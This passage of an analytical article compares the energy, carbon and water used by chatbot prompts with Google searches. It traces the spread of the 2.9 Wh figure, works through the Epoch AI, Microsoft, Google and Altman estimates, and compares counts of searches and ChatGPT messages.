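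The IEA and EPRI included the tenfold comparison with Google to give readers a sense of scale, and it was much easier to quote than a growth scenario. Neither organisation based its forecasts on it. The IEA wrote that counting the AI servers likely to be sold was a more comprehensive method. EPRI used market projections and expert assessments to project growth in American data centres of 3.7% to 15% a year.

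Journalists then credited the number to whichever institution they had found it in. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the 2.9 Wh to EPRI and cited Goldman Sachs alongside it for the tenfold claim. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited the IEA and stated without qualification that every ChatGPT request consumes 2.9 Wh. In March 2025, a month after Epoch AI had published its estimate of 0.3 Wh, Trindade Pereira (2025) gave 2.9 Wh in Euronews and credited EPRI. EPRI and the IEA were both repeating one multiplication by de Vries, and nobody who passed it on had added any data about ChatGPT, but someone who read all three articles could reasonably conclude that the two institutions had each studied ChatGPT and agreed.

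### The criticism and the case for the early authors

Luccioni and colleagues tried to trace the claim and see how far it had spread. Of the 100 articles they examined, 53 repeated it and 22 gave another precise number, often expressed in households or light bulbs. They suspect that most of these other numbers also started from 3 Wh. Only 5 articles called for caution or more transparency.

They overstate when they say that the 75 articles with a number give it without mentioning uncertainty "or even citing the sources", because their own example of the 53, Trindade Pereira's article, names EPRI. Naming EPRI doesn't help readers much, though, because they would have to go from EPRI to de Vries and from there to SemiAnalysis to find out that the figure assumes 1,500-word answers. The sample covers what Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption" up to 11 April 2025, so it shows what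 people looking up the subject would have found, not how often the press in general repeated the claim.

Luccioni and colleagues object to both halves of the ratio. They argue that Hennessy knew ChatGPT's costs only second-hand, because he had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which ran OpenAI's computers. They add that the search figure was 16 years old and came from a time when search engines used simpler methods. The objection to the search figure is sound, but the one about Hennessy is weaker, since he spoke of language models in general and, as Alphabet's chairman, could well have known the costs of its own models.

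A more basic problem is that Hennessy was talking about money. Luccioni and colleagues quote the word "cost" but don't raise this objection. They also trace the claim only through Hennessy. His interview explains the round figure of 3 Wh, but the 2.9 Wh that the IEA and EPRI printed didn't depend on it.

The people who made the first estimates have a good defense, because they had no company figures to work from. Anyone who wanted a number in 2023 had to build one from guesses. Luccioni and colleagues blame much of the problem on the companies' secrecy. In May 2025, 84% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, went to models whose makers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact.

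The early authors were also fairly open about their methods. Patel and Ahmad listed their assumptions and asked readers to challenge them. De Vries pointed out that servers would rarely run at full capacity and that cooling would add to the total, and he explained at length why his worst case for Google was unlikely. He concluded by warning against extreme predictions in either direction. Multiplying a cost ratio by 0.3 Wh was a mistake, but 2.9 Wh was a defensible upper estimate for early 2023. Organisations with far more readers later made a larger mistake by dropping the caveats and continuing to use the number as the technology changed.

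The IEA now estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year in recent years. If ChatGPT used 2.9 Wh per answer in February 2023, that rate would have cut the same answer to about 0.3 Wh by February 2024, three months before EPRI published its report. Instead of its 2024 comparison, the IEA now quotes the companies' own figures of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and about 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*

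## How much energy and computation a chatbot answer takes

Four sources have replaced the figure of 2.9 Wh for an ordinary text answer with figures between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh. Epoch AI and a team at Microsoft calculated theirs from the speed and power draw of AI chips. Google measured its own machines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a number without saying how he got it. The four sources defined a typical prompt differently, and three did not give the mean, which is needed to estimate total energy.

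### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI based its February 2025 estimate on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or how efficiently its machines ran, so Epoch AI had to make an assumption at every step.

1. GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for any one token, a common design called a mixture of experts. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 200 billion operations.
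2. An answer has 500 tokens, so it takes 100 trillion operations.
3. The model runs on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do 989 trillion operations a second at best. In practice it achieves 10% of that, so an answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
4. Including its share of the server and the building's overheads, a chip draws up to 1,500 watts. On average it draws 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.

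Running at 1,050 watts for one second uses 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh. The user waits longer than a second for the answer because the chip works on many answers at once, and each gets only part of the chip's time.

Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for some of the inputs to its estimate. Its best guess for GPT-4o's size was 200 billion parameters, but it used 400 billion because the true number could be twice the guess. Answers in a large set of real chatbot conversations averaged under 270 tokens. With answers of that length and everything else unchanged, the estimate would be about 0.16 Wh.

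The 10% in step 3 is the hardest number to check. Chips run far below their peak when they generate text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI estimated how far below from what companies charged to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open model whose size is public. Generating a million tokens would cost about 22 cents if H100s rented for $2 an hour and ran at full speed. The average price was $3.50, sixteen times as much. If these companies made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak for 8-bit arithmetic. Step 3 uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, so the same output is about 13% of the 16-bit peak, reasonably close to the assumed 10%.

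This is a better use of prices than converting Hennessy's cost ratio into watt-hours. Renting chips is almost certainly the largest cost of running an open model, and the companies that run these models compete on price, so their prices are a fair guide to chip time. If they make a profit, their chips are busier than the calculation suggests and each answer takes less energy.

Epoch AI got anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh when it used other plausible values for model size, answer length and chip utilisation. Some answers may therefore use 2.9 Wh, but by this calculation an answer of ordinary length would need a much larger model or much lower chip utilisation to use that much.

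### The Microsoft equation

Oviedo and colleagues avoided guessing at the chips' utilisation by starting from how fast real servers produce text. Their equation, slightly rearranged, is:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ throughput (tokens per second) ÷ 3.6

Throughput is the number of tokens a server writes each second for all its users. Dividing the length of an answer in tokens by the throughput gives the seconds of server time the answer uses. Multiplying that time by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts this to watt-hours. The original equation has one more factor, for future efficiency gains, which is set to 1 for present-day estimates.

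Take Llama 3.1 405B on a server with eight H100s. The server draws at most 10.2 kW, and 70% of that is 7.14 kW. In one benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues use, such a server writes 2,050 tokens a second. With a 300-token answer and a PUE of 1.2:

1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ 2,050 ÷ 3.6 = 0.35 Wh

A second benchmark of the same model, with the same chips and the same input and output lengths, ran faster, at 3,662 tokens a second, probably because of better software or settings. At that speed, the answer takes 0.19 Wh, just over half the earlier estimate.

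### Why batching matters

Throughput is high because servers process many users' requests together, or in batches. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which takes longer than doing the arithmetic for a single user. The chip can therefore use the same read to compute tokens for dozens of other users.

Memory speed limits how fast a server can answer a single user. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 405 billion bytes at 8 bits each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so eight of them can read the whole model about 66 times a second. Without other optimizations, each token for a single user requires one such read, so the server can't write more than about 66 tokens a second. With a full batch of requests, it writes 2,050 or more. The server draws less power with one user, but nowhere near thirty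 times less, so each answer takes far more energy.

Microsoft compares this to an airline, where a large carrier can keep moving passengers around to fill its planes, but a small one with a few flights can't do much about half-empty ones. However, larger batches generally make each user wait longer for the next token.

Some of the best-known tests of open models handled one request at a time, which makes them easy to compare with each other but unrepresentative of a busy chatbot. Oviedo and colleagues adjusted several published figures to assume H100 chips and 8-bit arithmetic, then compared them with their own medians. All figures in the table are in watt-hours per ordinary text query.

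| Model | Median by the equation | Measured with production-style serving | Published figure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.04 and 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 | 0.21 and 0.21 | none listed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | none listed | 2.25 |

The figures in the last column are about 4 to 20 times those in the first, hence the paper's claim that such work overstates energy "by 4–20×". Two of them are IEA estimates from 2025, and the third is a measurement by the AI Energy Score project. Elsworth and colleagues at Google noticed the same problem, pointing out that in two benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B answered about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt.

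The single-request tests measured electricity use, and their results apply to someone who runs a model alone on a rented server, but multiplying them by ChatGPT's traffic would give a wrong estimate of its total energy use.

### The Microsoft result

For their main estimate, Oviedo and colleagues used three open models with over 200 billion parameters, which they consider comparable in size to GPT-4o. They ran the equation 10,000 times with randomly drawn answer lengths, power levels and PUE values. The median result was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Most of that spread comes from answer length, which had a median of 300 tokens but often exceeded 600.

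This is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure, but Epoch AI assumed an answer of 500 tokens. For 300 tokens, its method gives about 0.18 Wh. At the same length, then, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.7, which is still decent agreement for methods that share few inputs.

All eight authors work for Microsoft, which runs AI models for customers and has an interest in a low figure. Microsoft has presented the result to business customers as an answer to whether AI can grow sustainably. The authors declared their employment and used only open models and public benchmarks, so outsiders can check the calculations. Oviedo and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper in *Joule* in 2026, with the same median as in the 2025 preprint. *Joule* also published de Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh in 2023.

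The more serious doubt is about the benchmarks, which measure how fast a server generates text when it has as much work as it can take. A chatbot has to begin answering within a second or so, and its traffic rises and falls, so its servers will often run below that speed, which would make 0.31 Wh too low. The hardware has the opposite effect, because the H100 came out in 2022, and a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, generated text from Llama 3.1 405B about three times as fast in an industry test. In *Energy use of AI inference*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, considers the paper useful for correcting bad per-query estimates but not as a model for every kind of AI work.

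### Google's measurement

Google is the only large chatbot company to have published a measurement together with its method. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and found the machines that ran them. They recorded the power going into those machines, added up the energy over a day or longer, and divided it by the number of prompts. They therefore didn't have to guess parameter counts, answer lengths or chip utilisation.

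Google reported that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overheads for about 0.02 Wh each. Multiplying a measurement of the chips alone by about 1.7 therefore gives an estimate of the total, at least in data centres like Google's. If the 0.21 Wh measured for Llama 3.1 405B covers only the chips, as most such measurements do, the total would be about 0.36 Wh. That is close to the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues calculated for the same model.

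The "median" of 0.24 Wh is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy used by the middle prompt. The researchers calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and found the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore includes that model's long answers, but it doesn't depend on how much energy the models with higher averages use.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines, which multiply to about 32. The improvements they list include mixtures of experts, arithmetic with fewer digits, and small models trained to imitate large ones.

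Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for the median prompt in May 2024. That is nearly three times the upper limit de Vries gave for ChatGPT in October 2023, and about 26 times Google's figure for a search. If this estimate is right, people who worried about chatbots' energy use in early 2024 were closer to the truth than they now appear, at least about Gemini.

The way Google defines the median may also have exaggerated the fall. As a hypothetical example, take a chatbot with a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.3 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts drops from 55% to 45% in a year, the middle prompt moves from the large model to the small one, and the median falls 27-fold, from 8 to 0.3 Wh. The mean falls only from about 4.5 to 3.8 Wh, and neither model has become more efficient. Google did improve its models, but it hasn't published each model's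 share of prompts or average energy use, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from this kind of shift between models.

Vahdat and Dean (2025) noted in Google's announcement of the results, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, that no independent third party had verified them. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton praised the study's detail but asked for percentiles and energy per token, which would show how much energy the most energy-intensive prompts use. He also pointed out that the study covers only the Gemini app. It leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode, the two products that would matter most for a comparison with search.

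Google defends its figures as representing the average user's experience, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses*. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, and a few models with little traffic, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. The median is fair for somebody wondering about their own short questions, but a power company would want to know about the prompts that use the most energy.

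### Carbon and water

Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt includes 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 grams mostly from making the hardware. The electricity figure depends on how emissions are counted. Google used a "market-based" rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys, wherever that power is generated. The "location-based" rate, which reflects the grids its data centres draw from, was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour.

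Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, objected to the market-based rate, as did de Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, according to PC Gamer. Mytton thinks the choice is defensible for a worldwide average but would have liked to see both. Elsworth and colleagues print both rates, so the other figure is easy to work out:

0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh = 0.083 g, plus 0.010 g for hardware = 0.093 g

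The critics' method triples the result, to about 0.1 grams per prompt. Google's 2009 figure for a search was higher, at 0.2 grams, because electricity grids were dirtier then. At the 2024 location-based rate, the electricity for a 0.3 Wh search would produce about 0.10 grams, roughly the same as a prompt.

The water figure of 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, caused a bigger argument. It includes water that evaporates while cooling Google's data centres, at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, but not water that evaporates at power stations. Ren told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information". He also objected that Google had compared its figure with his estimates of up to 50 millilitres, which did include power stations.

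Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replied that the article never gave the full amount of water, and worked it out. The power plants that supply American data centres use an average of 4.52 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Using a rounded figure of 0.3 Wh per prompt, Masley got a total of 1.62 millilitres. Google's own figure of 0.24 Wh gives 1.08 millilitres at the power station and 1.34 millilitres in total.

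So Ren was right that the omission matters, since it excludes about four-fifths of the water. He was also right about the comparison, as Masley concedes. But the corrected figure is still less than a tenth of the 16.9 millilitres that Ren's paper gave as the American average for an older model. Cooling water use also varies widely between data centres. Microsoft estimates that its own use between zero and 0.067 millilitres per query.

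### Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

OpenAI's only public figure comes from a parenthetical remark in a blog post Altman published on 10 June 2025. He wrote that "the average query" uses 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water (quoted in Willison, 2025).

According to Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Altman didn't say whether a "query" meant one exchange or a whole conversation, which model, period or place his figure covered, or whether it included cooling and other supporting systems. Elsworth and colleagues concluded that Altman's figure couldn't be compared with any other. Ritchie never put much weight on the figure alone, but takes it more seriously because Epoch AI had independently arrived at about 0.3 Wh.

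Altman's water figure of 0.000085 gallons is 0.32 millilitres, which works out at 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is near Google's rate for cooling alone and far below the rate for power stations, so he was probably counting only water used at the data centre.

By "average," Altman may have meant the mean or, just as plausibly, a typical query, and OpenAI hasn't clarified which. If he meant the mean, his is the only company figure that readers can properly multiply by a number of prompts to estimate a total.

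### From the median to the mean

Of the four sources, only the paper by Oviedo and colleagues has enough information to work out a mean for certain, although they don't state it. They estimate that a billion ordinary queries take 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. That total includes their factor of 1.31 for running a whole fleet of servers. Dividing by it gives a mean of about 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the median of 0.31 Wh from the same simulation.

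Most of the gap comes from variation in answer length. Oviedo and colleagues drew the lengths from an exponential distribution, in which short answers are the most common but a few are very long. If the median of such a distribution is 300 tokens, the mean is about 430, or 1.44 times the median. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the three models and from variation in power and PUE. The result depends on the assumed distribution of lengths. Real conversations might have a longer tail, which would raise the mean further.

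The factor of 1.31 is the product of three smaller factors. Traffic that varies between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day adds 8%, because a nearly idle server still draws 2.7 kW. Network equipment adds 10%, and spare machines for failures and surges add another 10%. The 0.73 Wh figure includes all three, so it is the better one for estimating a chatbot service's electricity use. The 0.56 Wh figure is better for comparison with estimates that leave them out, such as Epoch AI's.

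Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh by 1.8 to get a mean for Gemini would be a mistake. The 0.24 Wh figure is already the average for one model, so it includes some of the long answers that raise the mean above the median. It omits Gemini's more energy-intensive models, whose effect on the mean could be small or very large. Google must know the mean, since its researchers collected the total energy and the total number of prompts before they calculated the median.

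### Newer figures

Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published an updated figure since August 2025. Google's 2026 environmental report again cited the 33-fold fall, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, even as the company's total footprint grew.

Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, gave the most recent independent figure, 0.6 Wh, in July 2026. This is double the 2025 estimate, but it includes energy for developing the model. He doesn't say how much, but it may be roughly half, because he still puts a response at about 100 trillion operations, as Epoch AI did in 2025.

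This is plausible given older numbers from Epoch AI. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 50 GWh. Spread over a year of a billion messages a day, that adds about 0.13 Wh to each message. According to a chart in Ostrovsky's article, the final training run is less than a quarter of the computing OpenAI uses for research and development. If all of that computing were attributed to chatbot messages, it could add 0.5 Wh or more to each one. Businesses and programmers use the same models, so the chatbot's share is smaller.

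The IEA's 2026 report also includes benchmark results, which Ritchie summarises. A medium-length text query used 0.05 Wh and a long one 0.3 Wh, counting only the chips. Other equipment and cooling can double those figures, giving a range of 0.1 to 0.6 Wh. This is well below the IEA's 2025 estimates that Oviedo and colleagues criticised.

None of these figures can be applied with much certainty to a prompt to a leading model in late 2026. If Gemini's energy per prompt had kept falling at the IEA's rate of tenfold a year since May 2025, the same prompt would now take about 0.01 Wh. But companies use part of the savings to run larger models that write more, and Ostrovsky believes growth in model size has outweighed the efficiency gains.

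### The ratio to a search

The table compares each figure with Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search. The last column instead uses 0.05 Wh, a rough guess at the energy a conventional search takes on today's hardware.

| Source and date | Wh per text prompt | Method | What it counts | Ratio to 0.3 Wh | Ratio to 0.05 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 0.3 (typical) | Calculation from operations | Servers and building overheads | 1 | 6 |
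| Altman, June 2025 | 0.34 ("average") | Not stated | Not stated | 1.1 | 7 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | 0.24 (median by model) | Measurement | Servers, idle machines and building overheads | 0.8 | 5 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | 0.31 (median) | Simulation from benchmarks | Servers and building overheads | 1 | 6 |
| The same | 0.56 (mean) | The same | The same | 1.9 | 11 |
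| The same | 0.73 (mean) | The same | Also networks, spare machines and uneven demand | 2.4 | 15 |
| IEA, 2026, in Ritchie | 0.1 to 0.6 | Chip benchmarks, doubled | Whole data centre | 0.3 to 2 | 2 to 12 |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 0.6 (typical) | Estimate | Also a share of model development | 2 | 12 |

Google's 2009 figure was for an average search, so the fairest comparison is with the mean for a chatbot. An ordinary text prompt uses about twice the energy Google reported for a search in 2009, and a short question to a small model uses less than Google's figure. An ordinary prompt could use about 5 to 15 times the energy of a modern search that returns only links. The old claim of ten to one falls within that range, but only by coincidence, because both of the figures behind it are probably too high for today.

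## Counting searches and counting prompts

The calculation depends partly on the number of queries, which outsiders have to estimate. Google and OpenAI presumably know how many requests they receive each day, but Google has published only two new totals since 2012, and OpenAI's latest dates from July 2025. Outsiders' estimates differ threefold for Google searches and 25-fold for prompts that resemble searches.

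### Google searches

The best number comes from Google, which wrote in March 2025 that it sees "more than 5 trillion searches" a year. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces this figure to internal data from that January. It works out to 13.7 billion searches a day, or about 158,500 a second. Google's previous total, from 2016, was "more than 2 trillion" a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*.

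Hours after Google's announcement, the audience-research firm SparkToro published an estimate of 5.9 trillion searches a year, based on data from Datos, which tracks the online activity of a panel of people. Dataconomy gives 16.4 billion searches a day, which is 5.9 trillion divided by 360 days. Dividing by 365 gives 16.2 billion.

| Searches a day | Where the number comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
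| 9 billion | Morgan Stanley, from 3.3 trillion a year | For 2022 |
| 27.6 billion | Patel and Ahmad, from 320,000 a second | February 2023 |
| 13.7 billion | Google, from "more than 5 trillion" a year | January 2025 |
| 16.4 billion | SparkToro and Datos, from 5.9 trillion a year | March 2025 |

Growth could explain most of the gap between 9 billion and 13.7 billion, so the two counts needn't conflict. SparkToro's *New Research* reports that Google searches per person rose 21.64% between 2023 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would turn 9 billion into 13.3 billion, though the data covers only desktop computers in the United States and is weak evidence for worldwide growth. SparkToro's total is probably a little high because, as the firm acknowledged, the Datos panel leans towards wealthier countries, where people search more.

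The SemiAnalysis figure is harder to explain. It is twice what Google reported two years later, and Patel and Ahmad say only that it came from "our sources". Perhaps 320,000 a second was a peak rate that they treated as an average. It may also have included requests that Google doesn't count as searches, such as those a browser sends for suggestions while someone is typing. Both explanations are guesses, but Google's later figure is a good reason to stop using 27.6 billion a day.

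Some estimates that seem to confirm Google's figure of 5 trillion searches a year add no new evidence. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Users Send 2.5 Billion Prompts a Day* relays a TechCrunch report that credits "independent researchers" with similar findings, including an estimate of 13.7 billion Google searches a day from the marketing firm NP Digital. Since 5 trillion divided by 365 is about 13.7 billion, NP Digital almost certainly just divided Google's figure.

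Google doesn't seem to have released a new total in 2026. Its marketing site, Think with Google, still gave the figure as "over 5 trillion" in its review of 2025. Since then Google has said only that use is growing. Pichai said in July that use of Search had reached an all-time high during the football World Cup, and in October that searches were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's totals for 2012 and 2025 imply growth of about 12% a year. If that continued, Google would now handle about 17 billion searches a day, and annual growth of 5% to 20% would give 15 to 20 billion. The 10 billion a day that Oviedo and colleagues used for all search engines was already too low when they published it.

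A search in 2026 may also not be the same unit as before. Gadget Hacks pointed out that Google didn't specify in its earnings remarks whether follow-up questions in AI Mode count as new searches, or whether a photo counts the same as typed words. Photos alone wouldn't change the count much. Google has reported more than 100 billion visual searches with its Lens tool, and even if they all fell within one year, they would be only about 2% of 5 trillion searches. Follow-up questions could matter more, because one conversation in AI Mode might add five searches to the count where a person would once have made one.

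The spread in search counts makes little difference to the electricity estimate. At 0.3 Wh each, 9 billion searches a day use about 1 TWh a year and 27.6 billion use about 3 TWh, both under 1% of the electricity used by the world's data centres.

### Messages to ChatGPT

OpenAI counts messages. Sam Altman said in December 2024 that ChatGPT received a billion a day, and by July 2025 the number was 2.5 billion, including 330 million from the United States, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. seoClarity, a company that sells search-marketing software, cites a figure of over 3 billion a day from an OpenAI statement made around the same time. That figure includes business and education accounts, which may explain the difference.

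The 2.5 billion figure that ABC News gave in 2026 dates from July 2025. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a running list of such figures, still gives it as OpenAI's latest. Meanwhile, the number of users has kept rising. OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users on 31 July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and in early November it put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

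Since messages and users have grown roughly in step, the user counts allow a rough estimate for late 2026.

| Date | Weekly users | Messages a day | Messages per weekly user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | 1 billion | 3.3 |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 2.5 billion | 3.6 |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 4.3 to 6.4 billion (estimated) | 3.6 to 5.4 (assumed) |

The lower estimate assumes that each person sends as many messages as in July 2025. The higher one adds 50%, because people write that much more after six months than when they signed up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The true figure is probably nearer the lower estimate, because newcomers who write less keep joining and pull the average down. Under either estimate, still multiplying by 2.5 billion probably leaves out 40% or more of today's messages.

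The table also casts doubt on Goodwin's claim in *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search* that much of the growth to 2.5 billion came from other companies' API calls. Between December 2024 and July 2025, weekly users grew by a factor of 2.3 and messages by a factor of 2.5, so new users explain nearly all of the increase.

### Other chatbots

Google reports how many people use its Gemini app but not how many prompts they send. The app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 and over a billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). User counts are a poor measure of traffic. Google said that queries in the app tripled in one quarter of 2025, and Pichai said in July 2026 that daily users had tripled in a year, while monthly users grew much more slowly.

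Rijo also cites the measurement firm Comscore, which found that Gemini received 30% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panel. If those shares are right, using ChatGPT to represent all chatbots now misses half of American prompts. If the same ratio held worldwide, which is very uncertain, Gemini would get 2.6 to 3.8 billion prompts a day.

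Other measures of ChatGPT's share give very different answers. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* found that ChatGPT had about four in five users of the leading chatbots outside China in 2025. Superlines lists ChatGPT's share as 46% of the worldwide audience for AI assistants, citing the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, and as 95% of the visits that AI services send to other websites. Depending on the share used, scaling up from ChatGPT to all chatbots could add about 5% to the number of prompts or more than double it. Only ChatGPT's share of prompts is suitable for this, and nobody has measured it worldwide. A full count would also need to include Meta AI and the Chinese chatbots, which most comparisons with Google leave out.

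### What people ask ChatGPT

Most attempts to compare ChatGPT with Google start from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. The paper uses a random sample of about a million messages that consumers sent between May 2024 and June 2025. AI models removed personal details and then sorted the messages, so no human read them. The sample leaves out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in.

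The United Nations University summarised the results in UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Nearly 80% of messages fall into three categories:

- Practical guidance, about 29%. This includes workout plans, creative ideas and tutoring, which alone makes up about a tenth of all messages.
- Seeking information, 24%, up from 14% earlier in the period. People ask about current events, products or recipes, much as they would with a search engine.
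- Writing, 24%, down from 36%. In two-thirds of these messages people want ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate a text that they supply.

Computer programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by intent. In 49% of messages, people asked for information or advice, in 40% they wanted ChatGPT to do a task, and in 11% they expressed something without wanting either. Some articles give 51.6% for asking, probably because 51.6% was the share at the end of the period and 49% is the average.

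Many chatbot prompts never replaced a search. Without a chatbot, someone who wanted a stiff email made friendlier would have rewritten it, asked a colleague or sent it as it was. Requests for images didn't replace searches either, and ChatGPT now generates 1.5 billion images a week, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). Requests for practical guidance are harder to classify, because a workout plan might replace one search, an evening of searches, a personal trainer or nothing.

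Because only some prompts replace searches, chatbots can increase energy demand even if a prompt and a search use the same amount of energy. Suppose both use 0.3 Wh and each information-seeking message replaces one search. Then 2.5 billion messages a day use 0.75 GWh, while the 600 million searches they replace would have used 0.18 GWh. The other 0.57 GWh is new demand.

### How the same messages give ratios of 210 and 8

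In 2025 Rand Fishkin, the chief executive of SparkToro, estimated that ChatGPT handled 66 million search-like prompts a day, compared with Google's 14 billion searches, which made Google 210 times larger. In *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, Patrick Stox of Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, put the ratio at 8.33. Both estimates started from 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day.

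Goodwin's report of the 66 million doesn't show the calculation, but the method in SparkToro's earlier comparison reproduces it:

2.5 billion messages ÷ 8 messages per conversation × 21.3% search-like = 67 million

The 21.3% comes from Chatterji and colleagues, and again is probably an average over the whole period, with 24% as the latest value. Stox didn't divide by anything:

2.5 billion messages × 65% search-like = 1.63 billion

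The two ratios differ by a factor of 25. Dividing by eight accounts for a factor of 8, the different shares account for a factor of 3.05, and Fishkin's rounding of Google's searches up to 14 billion accounts for the remaining factor of 1.02. The table shows the results of applying other rules to the same messages, always with Google at 13.7 billion searches a day.

| Counting rule | Search-like queries a day | Google searches for each one |
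|---|---|---|
| SparkToro: 8 messages per conversation, 21.3% search-like | 67 million | 206 |
| The same with 3 messages per conversation | 178 million | 77 |
| Information-seeking messages, 24% | 600 million | 23 |
| "Asking" messages, 51.6% | 1.29 billion | 11 |
| Stox: anything people used to do on Google, 65% | 1.63 billion | 8.4 |
| Every message | 2.5 billion | 5.5 |

SparkToro divides by eight because people may send a chatbot several messages before they get an answer. Eight is the mean length of all ChatGPT conversations, according to research by the marketing company Semrush. The median is three. Peec AI's *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT* objects that the mean includes every kind of use, and long sessions of drafting and rewriting probably raise it. If conversations that resemble searches typically take three messages, Google's lead falls from 206 to 77.

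A bigger problem is that SparkToro applies the division only to ChatGPT. When people don't find what they want on Google, they change a few words and search again. Google counts each attempt, so comparing conversations with searches favours Google. A fair comparison would set messages against searches, or chatbot conversations against search sessions.

Stox's 65% has a different weakness, since it comes from his own reading of the study's examples. He argues that people have long used Google to translate, do sums and solve coding problems, uses the researchers classified under other headings. Ahrefs finds hundreds of millions of translation searches a month, which supports his argument. But searching for advice on an error message is a different service from having a chatbot rewrite the program. His 65% is closer to the share of prompts on topics people also search for on Google than to the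 share of prompts that replaced a search.

A service's rank can vary widely depending on how searches are counted. Stox ranks ChatGPT above Microsoft's Bing, which he estimates handles 1.2 billion searches a day. By SparkToro's method, ChatGPT ranks below DuckDuckGo, a small search engine with about 108 million searches a day.

An energy estimate should use neither adjustment. ChatGPT has to run a model, which takes electricity, for every message, including follow-ups and requests unlike a search, such as one for a poem. The estimate should therefore multiply the average energy per prompt by the total number of messages. The share of messages that resemble searches is useful only for estimating how many searches ChatGPT might displace and how much electricity those searches would have used.

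### OpenAI's claim of one-fifth

In November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's search volume. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found this surprising because Google says its own searches are at a record high.

Fry's rule is simpler than SparkToro's or Stox's because he counts a question if it makes ChatGPT search the web. Requests for writing, code or definitions don't count, nor do simple instructions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed a report from The Verge (*OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%*, 2026). Fry didn't say where his number for Google came from. A fifth of Google's daily searches is 2.7 billion if he used the figure of 13.7 billion, or 3.4 billion if he used the 2026 estimate of 17 billion.

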